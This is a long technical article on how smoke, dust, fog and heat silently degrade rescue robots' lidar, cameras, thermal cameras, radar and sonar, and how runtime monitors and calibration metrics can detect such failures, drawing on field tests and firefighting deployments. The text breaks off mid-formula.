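# Knowing when perception has failed in smoke, heat and other degraded environments

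## Rescue robots, their sensors and undetected failure

Rescue robots are ground vehicles, legged machines and drones that emergency services send into places too dangerous for people, such as burning buildings, collapsed structures and mines. The conditions that make these places dangerous also tend to ruin data from the sensors the robots depend on. Smoke, dust and fog are obscurants, airborne matter that blocks or scatters the signal a sensor uses. Heat and glare also degrade sensor data. Engineers have worked for decades on sensors that cope with these conditions, but it is often harder to build a machine that can detect when its sensor data no longer describe its surroundings.

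A robot driving through a smoke-filled tunnel may find its way with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The lidar records a point wherever something reflects a pulse. In clear air the points lie on the walls and floor, but in smoke many of them lie on smoke particles instead. The lidar still produces points at its usual rate and gives no error message. *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (Kyuroson, Koval and Nikolakopoulos, 2023) describes a filter that removes these points before the robot checks for collisions, since the robot could otherwise mistake smoke for an obstacle. The US defence research agency DARPA included the same hazard in its Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground. Motion-triggered machines on the course released artificial smoke, which showed up in both the camera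 and the lidar data, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

### What the sensors measure

A visible-light camera needs illumination and a clear line of sight. The lamps on the CERBERUS robots reached about 7 metres. A thermal camera detects the long-wave infrared radiation (8 to 14 micrometres) that objects emit. It works in darkness and through smoke, but it needs temperature differences, and mines have few. Joe Bartels of the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, whose project drove a rover through a smoke-filled mine, reported that thermal features underground are often too faint and sparse for standard navigation software.

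Lidar gives the most detailed geometry. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a drive through a Swedish tunnel with a lidar that has a range of 100 metres and takes 300,000 points a second. Beside it were millimetre-wave radars, whose radio waves, about 5 millimetres long, pass through smoke almost undisturbed. These small radars reach only 8 to 10 metres, and they return a scatter of flickering points in which a person could not make out the tunnel. An inertial sensor (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation and needs no view of the surroundings, so smoke cannot affect it. But its small errors add up, and a position calculated from it alone soon drifts.

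The robot has to work out where it is from these data. Satellite positioning does not reach underground and is poor inside buildings, so robots usually rely on odometry, which estimates a machine's own motion from its sensors. Lidar odometry, as *LOCUS* (2020) describes it, compares consecutive scans and computes the movement that would line them up. If a wall stood 10 metres ahead in one scan and stands 9.8 metres ahead in the next, the robot has moved 20 centimetres towards it. To build a map, the software places every scan at the robot's estimated position and merges the scans into one model of the space. Most systems estimate position and build the map at the same time, which is called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). An error in the estimated position therefore distorts the map, and the software then matches new scans against the distorted map.

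### Loud and silent failure

Sensors can fail loudly or silently. In a loud failure, the data stop, for example because a cable burns through or the driver software crashes, and a simple timer is enough to detect it. In a silent failure, wrong data keep arriving at the normal rate and in the normal format. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports both in smoke-filled tunnels. On one route the lidar updates stopped, and on another they continued while the lidar odometry diverged.

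Odometry software is prone to silent failure because it searches for the movement that best aligns two scans, and there is always a best alignment, even when both scans show only drifting smoke. Unless someone has added a check on the quality of the match, the software reports a position even when the match is poor.

The smoke test in *AF-RLIO* (2025) suggests that an odometry failure may be hard to detect from individual steps. A ground robot drove through an outdoor area full of smoke from generators while four odometry methods estimated its path. FAST-LIO2, which relies on lidar and an inertial sensor, failed as soon as it encountered the smoke. One method, evidently FAST-LIO2, had an error of 12.8 metres over the whole path, against 0.55 to 0.67 metres for the three that used radar. But its error over each short stretch was 0.141 metres, only about a quarter larger than the others' error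 of about 0.115 metres. A check of only whether each step looked plausible could easily have passed all four methods.

Those figures exist because the researchers had a reference path to compare with. A robot in a burning building has none, and even researchers struggle to get one. Mukherjee and colleagues found that no sensor on their robot could serve as a reference once a fog machine had filled the tunnel, so they relied on 11 metres of straight path and 15 metres of curve that they had marked out beforehand with a measuring tape. In a coal-mine test, *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026) compared estimated positions with 20 points surveyed in advance, and gave the same failure mark to methods that crashed and methods whose estimates diverged. A crash is easy for a robot to detect, but divergence can go undetected until the estimates become absurd.

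### Three tasks

Discussions of robots in smoke tend to conflate three engineering tasks, but a robot can succeed at one while failing at the others.

**Sensing through the obscurant** relies on hardware such as radar and thermal cameras, and on signal processing such as filters that remove smoke points. As a simple measure, the CERBERUS team suggested setting the lidar to keep only the strongest reflection from each pulse, reasoning that a wall usually reflects more than the smoke in front of it.

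A **monitor** detects failed sensing by judging, during operation, whether a sensor or an estimate can be trusted. Robots with better hardware still need one, because each added sensor can also corrupt the combined estimate. In clear air, Mukherjee and colleagues got about four times as much position error with six radars as with one, because some of the added measurements were inconsistent or poor.

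**Acting safely afterwards** means having a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour for when the normal one can no longer be trusted. Even perfect failure detection is of little use if the robot's only response is a bad one. The robot might slow down, back out the way it came, or hand control to a person. Stopping may be the right choice in an empty corridor, but it can destroy the robot if it is next to a fire, or block the crew behind it in a narrow stairwell.

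The distinction also matters outside rescue work. The US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in fog, glare and dust is largely about detecting poor visibility and warning the driver, and much less about making cameras see through fog.

### How fire services use robots in late 2026

For now, people still do the detecting and deciding in most fire services. Drones are the most common machines. *How drones and AI are changing the way we fight wildfires* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that the US Forest Service went from 734 drone flights in 2019 to more than 17,000 in 2024. Federal agencies use drones to map fires, find hotspots and ignite controlled burns, while robots for rough terrain are still in testing (Hossain, 2026, *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response*). Some departments also fly drones indoors. Massachusetts supplies local fire departments with interior drones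 that stream live video to a safe location, and it has sent out drones with certified pilots for about ten years (Massachusetts Department of Fire Services, *DFS Adds New Interior Drone Resources to Support Fire/Rescue Operations*). In a 2025 Verizon survey of first responders, 15% used drones or robots every day and 48% expected to within five years (McNabb, 2025, *Nearly Half of First Responders Expect Daily Drone Use Within Five Years*).

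Ground robots are fewer and heavier. In October 2020 Los Angeles put into service the Thermite RS3, a tracked vehicle that can pump 2,500 gallons (about 9,500 litres) of water a minute. The LAFD (2020) described it as remotely operated, with a video feed to the controller. Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* reports that operators can stand 900 feet (about 275 metres) away and watch four cameras, one of them thermal. In January 2026 the department sent a robot into a culvert to attack a fire 154 feet (47 metres) inside, which kept its crews out of toxic smoke, according to Firehouse's *Robot Helps LAFD Extinguish Debris Fire in Tunnel* (2026). New York's fire department has had two robot dogs since 2022 for certain hazardous situations. In Ukraine, the company Rovertech has built a second firefighting robot with the state emergency service. The 1.3-ton machine throws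 water up to 50 metres and can carry out the wounded, according to *Ukraine's new 1.3-ton robot firefighter shoots water up to 50 meters* (Zoria, 2026). Some of the more spectacular machines are still prototypes, and the Chinese robot dog in Xinhua's *This firefighting robot dog can withstand 1,000°C!* (2026) spent its ten minutes in the flames during a test.

Most firefighting robots appear to be remotely controlled, though a firm percentage is hard to find. The Society of Fire Protection Engineers' *Robotics in Firefighting* says that outdoor ground robots for firefighting are predominantly vehicles that an operator controls from a distance. *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Betta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 first responders in eight countries, most of whom thought that few of the robots in the field could run fully autonomously.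 One possible exception comes from a trade newsletter. Knoop's *Robots on the fireground, drones catching rekindles* reports that Hyundai gave Korean fire departments four robots that navigate by themselves. This is thin evidence, and the donation doesn't show how the robots perform in service.

Remote control hides the problem of silent failure because the operator monitors the robot's perception. An operator who sees the video turn grey knows at once that smoke is blocking the camera. This works only while the video gets through, and an emergency in Germany showed how fragile the video link can be.

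In November 2024 a fire damaged a chemical plant, and two weeks later an explosive, shock-sensitive gas was found in one of the reactors. A valve beside the reactor had to be opened, but nobody could safely go within about 200 metres. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robotics task force opened it with a remotely controlled tracked robot. The team removed its own sensor module, which had a lidar, thermal cameras and software to assist the operator. The module needed a Wi-Fi link that the team could not set up over that distance in the time they had, and its housing could not withstand the corrosive air and the firefighting water. The operator instead relied on the manufacturer's cameras, which sent three video streams (front, rear and gripper) over a low-bandwidth radio. The short approach to the valve took ten minutes in poor light, with a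 member of the plant's crisis team identifying the reactor on the screen. The task force also abandoned a drone flight inside the building because the radio signal did not penetrate far enough.

The mission succeeded, but with far less equipment than researchers would assume in a paper. It also suggests that autonomy will be needed first deep inside structures, where brick and steel cut the radio link and the robot loses the operator who was monitoring it.

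### Measuring whether a warning can be trusted

A monitor that checks sensor data in place of the operator can flag good data (a false alarm) or pass bad data (a miss). Suppose a robot records 1,000 lidar scans, of which smoke has spoiled 50. Its monitor flags 40 of the spoiled scans, a miss rate of 20%, and 95 of the 950 good ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. Of the 135 flags, 95 are false. When bad data are rare, even a decent monitor produces mostly false alarms, and people learn to ignore it or switch it off.

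Most monitors produce a score, and an engineer picks the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the score independently of the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case, here a spoiled scan, scores higher than a random negative case, here a good scan. For example, if three spoiled scans score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two good scans score 0.5 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one spoiled and one good scan. The spoiled scan scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

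Ranking is not enough if someone has to act on the number itself. Ruan and colleagues asked their first responders how accurate a robot's interpretation of a scene (such as what an object is or where the danger lies) would have to be. On average, they wanted 74.6% accuracy to trust it and 67.8% to find it useful. One respondent gave no figure and would accept any accuracy as long as the system told responders how reliable it was.

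This person was asking for calibration, which is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If software that marks possible victims in a thermal image makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 60 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. By the averages in the survey, a firefighter who reads "90%" would trust the software, although its real accuracy of 60% is below what the group would call useful.

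Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns such gaps into one number. One sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − confidence|

The ECE of the 100 predictions above is 0.30. Adding another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 57 are right, lowers it to ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.03 = 0.165.

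A monitor can score well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Halving every score a monitor produces leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but may ruin the calibration. A program that attaches 60% confidence to every prediction and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Both numbers also depend on the test data, most of which come from clear air. Suppose a detector makes 950 predictions in clear air and 50 in smoke, all at 90% confidence. It gets 855 right in clear air (90%) and 20 right in smoke (40%). Over the whole set, the accuracy is 87.5% and the ECE is 0.025, which most engineers would call well calibrated, but the ECE for the smoke predictions alone is 0.50.

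## What smoke, dust, fog and heat do to each sensor

Smoke, dust and fog are clouds of small particles that absorb some of the light passing through them and scatter some of it in other directions. In a uniform cloud, light loses the same fraction of its strength with every metre it travels. If β (the extinction coefficient) is the rate of loss per metre, the fraction of the light that survives a distance of z metres is

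t = exp(−βz)

A camera in such air receives a mixture. Some of the light comes from the object, weakened on the way. The rest comes from the particles, which scatter light from lamps, flames or the sky into the lens. The standard formula for the mixture, often called Koschmieder's law, is

I = J t + B(1 − t)

Here I is the brightness the camera records, J is the object's brightness in clear air, and B is the brightness of the cloud where it is thick enough to hide everything behind it.

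The formula leads to a definition of visibility. Suppose a camera points at a black object (J = 0) with thick haze behind it. The haze has brightness B and the object appears with brightness B(1 − t), so the object is darker than its background by Bt. Its contrast, which is that difference divided by the brightness of the background, is simply t. By convention, an object stops being visible when its contrast falls to 2%. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.02 and solving for V gives the visibility range:

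V = 3.912/β

Smoke with V = 10 m therefore has a β of 0.39 per metre. An object 10 metres away keeps 2% of its contrast, and one 5 metres away keeps 14%. Smoke weakens a lidar's signal more because the pulse crosses it twice. Over 10 metres of this smoke, 2% of the light reaches the object and 2% of that returns, which leaves 0.04%.

β depends on the wavelength as well as the smoke. Soot weakens long waves less than short ones (Kim, 2014, *Autonomous Navigation, Perception and Probabilistic Fire Location for an Intelligent Firefighting Robot*), so a sensor that uses longer waves has a longer visibility range in the same smoke. Researchers can also use the formula to add fog of a chosen density to clear photographs, which is one way to test vision-language models (AI systems that answer questions about images).

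### Cameras

Smoke reduces the contrast in a camera image, and the loss grows with distance. Most cameras store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose the visibility V is 10 metres, the smoke has a brightness of 200, and a camera faces a white sign (240) next to a black door (20). At 5 metres, the camera records 206 for the sign and 175 for the door. At 10 metres, it records 201 and 196. At 20 metres, it records 200 for both, so no software can recover the door from that image.

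This failure is silent, because the frames are still correctly exposed and a program that looks for obstacles in them may simply find none.

A robot's own lamps can worsen its camera's view, because the smoke nearest the lens scatters the most light back into it. Bartels's talk at the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute described Episcan3D, a sensor that reduces this scatter by lighting the scene with one ray at a time. It improved viewing through light smoke, but heavy smoke still blocked it.

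Glare from flames or a low sun drives camera pixels to their maximum value, and the detail in that part of the image is lost. The camera doesn't report this failure either, although a program can easily count how many pixels are at 255, the maximum in an 8-bit image.

### Lidar

A lidar pulse has to come back strong enough to stand out from the noise. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, set out the formula for the strength of an echo. Leaving out the constants, an echo from a surface at distance R with reflectivity ρ has the strength

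P ∝ (ρ / R²) × exp(−2βR)

The exponent contains a 2 because the signal passes through the smoke on the way out and again on the way back. The R² term makes echoes from near objects much stronger than echoes from far ones, which is a problem in smoke. With V = 10 m, distance alone makes the echo from a wall 10 metres away 100 times weaker than it would be at 1 metre, and the smoke lets through only 0.04% of what remains. An echo from smoke 1 metre away keeps 46%. The nearby smoke therefore has to reflect only about one hundred-thousandth as well as the wall to return an equally strong echo.

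This also limits the CERBERUS team's advice to keep only the strongest reflection from each pulse. Li and colleagues ran their lidar in that mode in a 30-metre fog chamber in France. They reduced visibility to about 10 metres, then let the fog clear while the lidar measured boards, a dummy, a car and traffic signs. One beam, pointed at a dark board 15 metres away, at first returned much shorter distances. The reported distance rose gradually as the fog thinned and became correct when visibility reached 77 metres, but nothing in the data marked the earlier distances as false.

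How soon an object reappeared depended mostly on how well it reflected the laser. At a distance of 15 metres, the lidar detected the traffic signs completely when visibility was only 15 metres, but it still barely registered the darkest board and the lower part of the dummy when visibility was 40 metres. The car's number plate appeared before its tyres and windows. For the same reason, a casualty in dark clothes would disappear from a scan before the reflective stripes on a firefighter's jacket.

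Li and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict the visibility at which the lidar would first measure a given surface correctly. For the darkest surfaces, it predicted a visibility of about 80 metres when the surface was 10 metres away and about 135 metres when it was 25 metres away. The model is a fair guide at short range, but its visibility predictions for dark objects 25 to 30 metres away were off by an average of 32 metres.

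Simpler formulas for lidar range can be badly wrong. *Perception Simplex* (2022), which deals with collision avoidance for self-driving cars, assumes that the range shrinks in proportion to the increase in β. With typical values for clear air and fog, this cuts the range by a factor of 100. The lidar in the French chamber has a range of 200 metres in clear air, so the formula predicts 2 metres in fog. But it measured every target at 15 metres when the visibility was 80 metres, in fog that was probably several times thicker than the formula's. The formula ignores the R² term, which helps near objects. It is therefore a cautious rule for deciding how fast a car may drive, but a poor prediction of what the lidar will detect.

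Dust behaves in much the same way. In *A probabilistic model for simulating the effect of airborne dust*, Goodin, Durst and colleagues (2013) measured how often two common kinds of lidar returned an echo from dust instead of from whatever was behind it. The probability closely followed the dust's optical depth, which is β times the cloud's thickness. A thin, dense puff and a long, faint haze with the same optical depth should therefore cause about the same number of false points. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) cites an earlier outdoor dataset in which dust also hid the obstacles behind it.

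When smoke absorbs enough of the pulse, no echo comes back. Kyuroson and colleagues describe a progression from no obstruction, through partial and full obstruction, to complete loss of data. Complete loss is easy to detect if the software expects a certain number of points. But a pulse sent down a long, open corridor may not return either, and software that treats a missing echo as free space will treat thick smoke as a clear path. For a moving robot, this is probably more dangerous than false points, which at least make it stop.

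Better lidars can record several echoes from each pulse. The first may come from smoke and the last from a wall, so software can keep the last one. This works until the smoke is so thick that no echo returns from the wall. In *Coherent Laser Ranging of Deforming Objects in Fires at Sub-Millimeter Precision* (2023), Hoehler, Chernovsky and colleagues used coherent laser ranging, a more elaborate method, to study how structural connections and vegetation respond to fire. It measured objects to within millimetres through flames up to 1.5 metres deep. Seeing through flames is a different problem from seeing through a corridor of soot, so this does not make lidar reliable in fires generally.

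### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras have two advantages in smoke. The radiation they detect has a wavelength much longer than the diameter of most soot particles, and it comes from the objects themselves, so it crosses the smoke only once. Water fog is harder to see through because its droplets can be as large as the wavelength.

An object at the same temperature as the wall behind it disappears from a thermal image. Baydemir (2026), in a review of the electronics used to find and fight wildfires, lists this "thermal crossover" among the main ways wildfire sensing fails, along with mistaking hot surfaces for fire. Stone, Petersen and Peterson (2026), in *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight*, add that snow, rain and recently wet surfaces flatten the temperature differences in a scene. Water sprayed by fire crews can therefore make thermal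 images harder to use.

A very hot object can reduce contrast in the rest of a thermal image. The detector records thousands of temperature levels, but most image software works with 256, so the camera has to compress them. *Keyframe-based Direct Thermal-Inertial Odometry* (Khattak, Papachristos and Alexis, 2019) describes how automatic gain control adjusts this compression to whatever is in view, so the contrast of the whole image can change when a hot object appears. Suppose the camera spreads the 256 levels evenly over the temperatures present. In a room between 15 and 25 °C, each level covers 0.04 °C. If a 600 °C flame enters the view, each level covers about 2.3 °C, and a person who is 10 °C warmer than the wall differs from it by about four levels. Their method avoids this problem by using the raw temperature data, but even raw data have a ceiling above which everything looks equally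 hot.

Smooth surfaces, especially metal, reflect heat radiation as a mirror reflects light. Kim's firefighting robot at first identified fires by applying simple thresholds to thermal camera images, which sometimes sent it in the wrong direction. Kim then trained a classifier to tell fire and smoke apart from their reflections and from other hot objects, and it was right 93.2% of the time on test images. Reflections are a silent failure that is hard to catch, because the camera detects real heat but shows it in the wrong place.

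Thermal cameras also have to interrupt their output for recalibration. Their pixels' responses gradually drift apart, which leaves a pattern on the image, so a shutter periodically closes and the camera resets the pixels against its uniform-temperature surface. Khattak and colleagues report interruptions of up to half a second, and Stone and colleagues report a quarter of a second to a full second. Stone and colleagues' drone flies at 30 metres a second, so it covers 7.5 to 30 metres without a usable image. Some cameras send no valid frames during the correction, so the gap is obvious. Others freeze the output, and a program that compares two identical frames may report that the drone has stopped.

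### Radar

The waves of a millimetre-wave radar are thousands of times longer than a typical smoke particle, and *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the effect of fog and smoke on them negligible. Radar pays for this with a coarse picture. Its distances are good, with a resolution of 4 to 10 centimetres according to *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars* (2025), but its directions are not. A radar has no lens or narrow beam to separate signals from different directions. It compares the signals at a row of antennas instead, and the smallest angle it can resolve, in radians, is roughly

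2 / (N sin θ)

where N is the number of antennas spaced half a wavelength apart, and θ is the angle between the row and the incoming signal. Straight ahead, sin θ is 1. A radar with eight antennas can therefore separate two objects only if they are about 0.25 radians (14 degrees) apart, which is 2.5 metres at a distance of 10 metres. A doorway at that distance merges with the walls on either side. To match a good lidar's 0.04 degrees, the row would need nearly 2,900 antennas.

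Radar also produces ghosts, which are false detections of objects where there are none. *RISE* (2025) describes how they arise when a fixed radar observes a moving person indoors. If the person stands 4 metres straight ahead of the radar, and both are 3 metres from a wall to one side, the direct echo puts the person at 4 metres. Some of the signal travels 7.2 metres to the person by bouncing off the wall, then returns directly. The radar halves the total of 11.2 metres and reports a second person behind the first, at 5.6 metres. A signal that bounces off the wall in both directions makes a third person appear 7.2 metres away, on the far side of the wall.

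Tunnels are worse, because walls, floor and ceiling all reflect radar. *Ghost Points Matter*, a 2025 study of roadside radar in tunnels, notes that discarding every point that appears to lie outside the tunnel leaves too few to detect vehicles reliably. The tunnel's geometry determines where these ghost points appear, so the study uses them to help locate vehicles, including those hidden behind others.

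Radar tends to fail silently, and smoke has little to do with it, since the same false points would appear in clear air. A robot that switches to radar because of smoke replaces one kind of unreliable data with another, though the switch is usually worthwhile.

### Sonar

Sonar measures distance by timing a sound pulse. Smoke particles barely affect it, and *SmokeNav* (Santos, 2013) lists it as immune to smoke. Santos combined sonar with a laser rangefinder on a small robot and injected smoke into a test arena of about 14 by 10 metres. The map was much better than either sensor alone would have produced, but still poor because sonar's resolution is very low.

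Heat can make sonar misjudge distance because sound travels faster in hot air, at about 343 metres a second at 20 °C and 458 at 250 °C. If software assumes the lower speed, it places an object 3 metres away in 250 °C smoke at 2.25 metres, and nothing in the signal reveals the mistake. Uneven heat can also bend or scatter the pulse until no echo returns. *Development of a sonar system to assist firefighter navigation*, a thesis from Texas, reports that ordinary ultrasonic rangefinders could not penetrate flames. The thesis also describes a sonar that did penetrate them and could detect where they ended. It uses pulse compression, in which the sensor sends a longer, coded sound and searches the returning noise for the same code.

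### What heat does to the hardware

Smoke close to a fire can be hotter than 250 °C, while manufacturers typically rate robot lidars and cameras for air up to about 60 °C. Some firefighting robots therefore carry their own cooling. Kim mentions the Chinese Firemote 4800, which has a cooling system and a water tank to help keep its body cool.

Before heat destroys a cable or chip, it causes errors that are harder to notice than an outright failure. An inertial sensor's zero point shifts as the sensor warms up, so the software calculates a small rotation that never happened. Heat also makes the readings of a thermal camera's pixels drift apart faster. Soot or condensation on a lidar's window weakens every pulse just as smoke would, so the data may still look smoky after the robot has left the smoke.

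The robot may also have no warning of the heat. *Understanding Fire Through* (2026), which describes a navigation method for robots near fires, points out that a thermal camera measures the surfaces of objects, not the air. A corridor with cool-looking walls can contain air hot enough to destroy the robot. A cheap external thermometer would help, but only once the robot is in the hot air.

### Eleven sensors in fire smoke

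These mechanisms suggest which sensors should keep working in a fire, and Joseph Starr and Brian Lattimer of Virginia Tech tested the prediction with real smoke. They compared eleven instruments: two thermal cameras, two visible-light cameras, two sonars, a radar, two lidars (one of which recorded multiple echoes), a night-vision device and a Kinect, which measures depth by projecting a pattern of infrared dots.

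The tests separated the effect of smoke density from that of heat. In one set, the smoke was dense, with visibility below 1 metre, but cooler than 100 °C. In the other, it was hotter than 250 °C but thin, with visibility above 5 metres. Kim, who worked in the same laboratory, summarises the results by type of sensor.

| Sensor | Dense, cooler smoke | Thin, hot smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Weakens at 4 m visibility, fails at 1 m | Works |
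| Colour camera | Weakens at 8 m visibility, fails at 1 m | Works |
| Kinect | Poor results even above 8 m visibility | Light from the fire floods the sensor |
| Night vision | Fails at about 4 m visibility | Light from the fire floods the sensor |
| Thermal camera | Works | Works |
| Radar | Works | Works |
| Sonar | Signal weakens somewhat as the temperature changes | Signal weakens as the temperature changes |

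Only radar and thermal cameras worked throughout. The multi-echo lidar did no better than the ordinary one in Kim's summary, which suggests that keeping the last echo helps only in moderate smoke. In larger tests in a smoke-filled room and hallway, lidar distances became unreliable when visibility fell below 4 metres. However dense the smoke was, radar located objects to within 1% of their distance, and a pair of thermal cameras, which measures depth by comparing two views, located them to within 10%.

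The 1% figure applies to distance, and radar is still weak at measuring direction. The radar also used a wavelength of about 11.5 millimetres, more than twice that of the small radars on most current robots. Starr later combined thermal stereo with a spinning lidar in his dissertation, *Rangefinding in Fire Smoke Environments* (2016).

### A tyre fire in a tunnel

The Virginia Tech tests reported fixed conditions, but smoke in a fire changes by the second. *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel* (Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka, 2023) describes a test on 15 November 2021 in a tunnel at the Erzberg in Austria. The team burned car tyres in a mixture of petrol and diesel, 5.3 metres in front of a colour camera, a thermal camera, a lidar and a radar. The sensors recorded ten panels at distances of 15 to 65 metres. Each panel had a chequered pattern for the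 camera, and every other panel also had a metal disc heated to about 40 °C.

In the first test the lidar lost the farthest panel, at 65.6 metres, and 2 minutes and 55 seconds later it lost the nearest, at 15.3 metres. Within 19 seconds of that period it lost four panels, from the sixth, 43 metres away, to the third, and could no longer detect any panel beyond about 21 metres. A robot that checked its lidar once a minute could have missed this drop until it was over.

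The lidar was an expensive surveying instrument that records multiple echoes, yet in the first test its range was only about 5 metres longer than the camera's. In the second test its range collapsed slightly before the camera's did. Ladstaedter and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a lidar measures only slightly farther through smoke than a person can see. Their figures probably overstate the range of both sensors in smoke, because the ventilation blew the smoke away from the instruments and the first few metres in front of them were often clear.

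The thermal camera detected the heated discs almost all the time, including at peak smoke, and firefighters stayed visible along the whole 70-metre course. But flames or very hot smoke passing close in front of the camera briefly dazzled it. The panels were nearly invisible at the start because they were the same temperature as the tunnel, and they became clear only as the fire warmed them. An exposed metal frame on the fifth panel reflected so much heat that the team covered it with tape before the second test.

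The setup favoured the thermal camera because the camera had a narrow field of view and the smoke had cooled considerably before drifting into it. A robot driving past the burning tyre would have had hot smoke directly in front of its lens.

There are no radar recordings from the thickest smoke in either test, because someone had to start and stop each recording by hand, which was impossible in those conditions. The first test has a gap of more than four and a half minutes, which covers the peak and most of the lidar's collapse. In the second, recording resumed about ten seconds after the densest phase. The radar detected the first five panels in every recording, and in the second test it picked up two firefighters at 26 and 36 metres whom the colour camera could hardly show. However, the team judged the radar images by eye and did not measure whether the signal had weakened. The case for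 radar at peak smoke therefore depends on the physics and on Starr and Lattimer's tests.

The radar's settings caused another silent fault. The team had chosen fine distance resolution, which limited the unambiguous range to about 40 metres, and the radar displayed anything farther away as if mirrored at that distance. The sixth panel, at 43 metres, would have appeared at about 37 metres, almost the same distance as the fifth panel.

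Other faults had nothing to do with smoke. The sensors' clocks failed to synchronise, and the lidar's was 18 seconds ahead. The thermal camera slowed from five images a second to fewer than two because the recording computer could not keep up. The team corrected for both afterwards by matching scenes and timestamps, but a robot using the data in real time would have combined scenes from different moments.

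### Why artificial smoke is a weak stand-in for fire

Real fires are dangerous and hard to repeat, so most robotics experiments use smoke machines. As recently as October 2026, tunnel tests by Mukherjee and colleagues used a theatrical fog machine with water-based fluid. Ladstaedter and colleagues burned tyres instead because preliminary tests had shown that cold smoke could not reproduce a real fire.

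*An Evaluation of Actual and Simulated Smoke Properties* (2005) compared smoke from three flaming fires with the output of smoke machines. The fires produced solid soot, which weakens light mainly by absorbing it, while the machines produced relatively large liquid droplets, which weaken light only by scattering it. Even at the same visibility range, droplets should scatter more of a lidar's pulse back to the sensor and create false points, while soot should absorb more of the pulse and create missing points. A filter that performs well in theatrical fog has therefore been tested mostly on false points. The difference is one of degree, because soot also scatters some light. The tyre smoke at the Erzberg showed up clearly as a cloud in the lidar scans.

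Hot smoke rises and often leaves clearer air near the floor. In one of the Erzberg scans, the lower part of a panel was still easy to measure while the upper part was vanishing, and the team recommends mounting sensors as low as possible. Smoke from a machine is usually cool, and its movement depends on the nozzle and the draught, so a test with it may show no benefit from a low sensor.

Tests in cold smoke don't expose the main weaknesses of thermal cameras and sonar, which come from heat. Hot plumes can saturate a thermal camera, flames can distort its contrast, and hot air changes the speed of sound that sonar relies on. A thermal camera that works perfectly in a foggy laboratory may therefore still fail in a fire.

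Perera (2015) found that smoke from flaming and from smouldering materials scatters and absorbs light very differently. Smouldering materials give off mostly liquid droplets, so a smoke machine may be a reasonable substitute for a smouldering mattress, but it is a poor one for a burning tyre.

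## Detecting bad sensor data as it arrives

The lidar kept delivering scans as smoke filled the Erzberg tunnel, but nothing in them marked when it began measuring the distance to smoke instead of a panel. A monitor for raw data has to detect this change from the data alone, before other software uses them to compute a position or map. It can check the age of the latest measurement, compute statistics on one sensor's output, compare two sensors, or learn what healthy data look like and flag deviations. The robot in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, the October 2026 tunnel study by Mukherjee and colleagues, used all four methods at once.

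### Old and repeated measurements

A robot's sensors run at different rates. The tunnel robot's inertial sensor took about 200 readings a second and its lidar 5 scans, so the software paired each inertial reading with the most recent scan. If the lidar stops, the software keeps pairing new readings with the last scan from before the failure. That scan contains good data, so any check of its contents will pass.

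The remedy is to check the age of the last scan as well. At every inertial reading, the monitor subtracts the time of the last scan from the current time and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.5 seconds. At 5 scans a second, seven scans in a row have been missed by then.

An age check can also miss some faults. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, catalogued the faults of vehicle cameras, lidars and radars and wrote 94 routines that insert them into recorded data. One routine makes a camera repeat its last good image. Another delivers images up to eight frames late, or 0.8 seconds at 10 images a second. A 1.5-second age limit would allow that delay, but a robot moving at 1.2 metres a second would travel about a metre in that time. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking the order of the frames as well as their time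 stamps. Repeated images are easier to detect, because pixel noise makes two real images differ even when nothing in the scene has moved.

### Statistics from a lidar scan

A drop in a lidar's point count can reveal smoke that absorbs the laser, but the count can stay normal through most of a failure. Phillips, Guenther and McAree (2017), in *When the Dust Settles*, measured the light pulses that a commercial lidar received through dust and established the four behaviours, from no obstruction to complete loss of data, that Kyuroson and colleagues describe. A pulse that reflects off the dust still produces a point, so a fully obstructed scan can contain its usual number of points, all at the wrong distance. The count drops only when the echoes disappear.

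Phillips and colleagues found that dust began to affect the lidar's measurements once the air let through less than 71 to 74% of the light, though this varied considerably with conditions. The lidar could still measure a dark target when only 6% of the light got through, and a retroreflective target (one that sends light straight back to its source, as road signs do) at 2%. If these percentages refer to a one-way trip, a lidar facing a wall 8 metres away could start to err in air with a visibility of 100 metres, which looks almost clear at that distance.

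They also found that the lidar's points fall on the leading edge of a dust cloud instead of scattering at random through it. This is a problem for the many monitors that recognise particles by their scatter.

*Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) describes a score of this type that requires no training. It divides the scan into small patches and computes the spatial autocorrelation of the distances in each patch:

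I = (N / W) × Σ w (r₁ − m)(r₂ − m) / Σ (r − m)²

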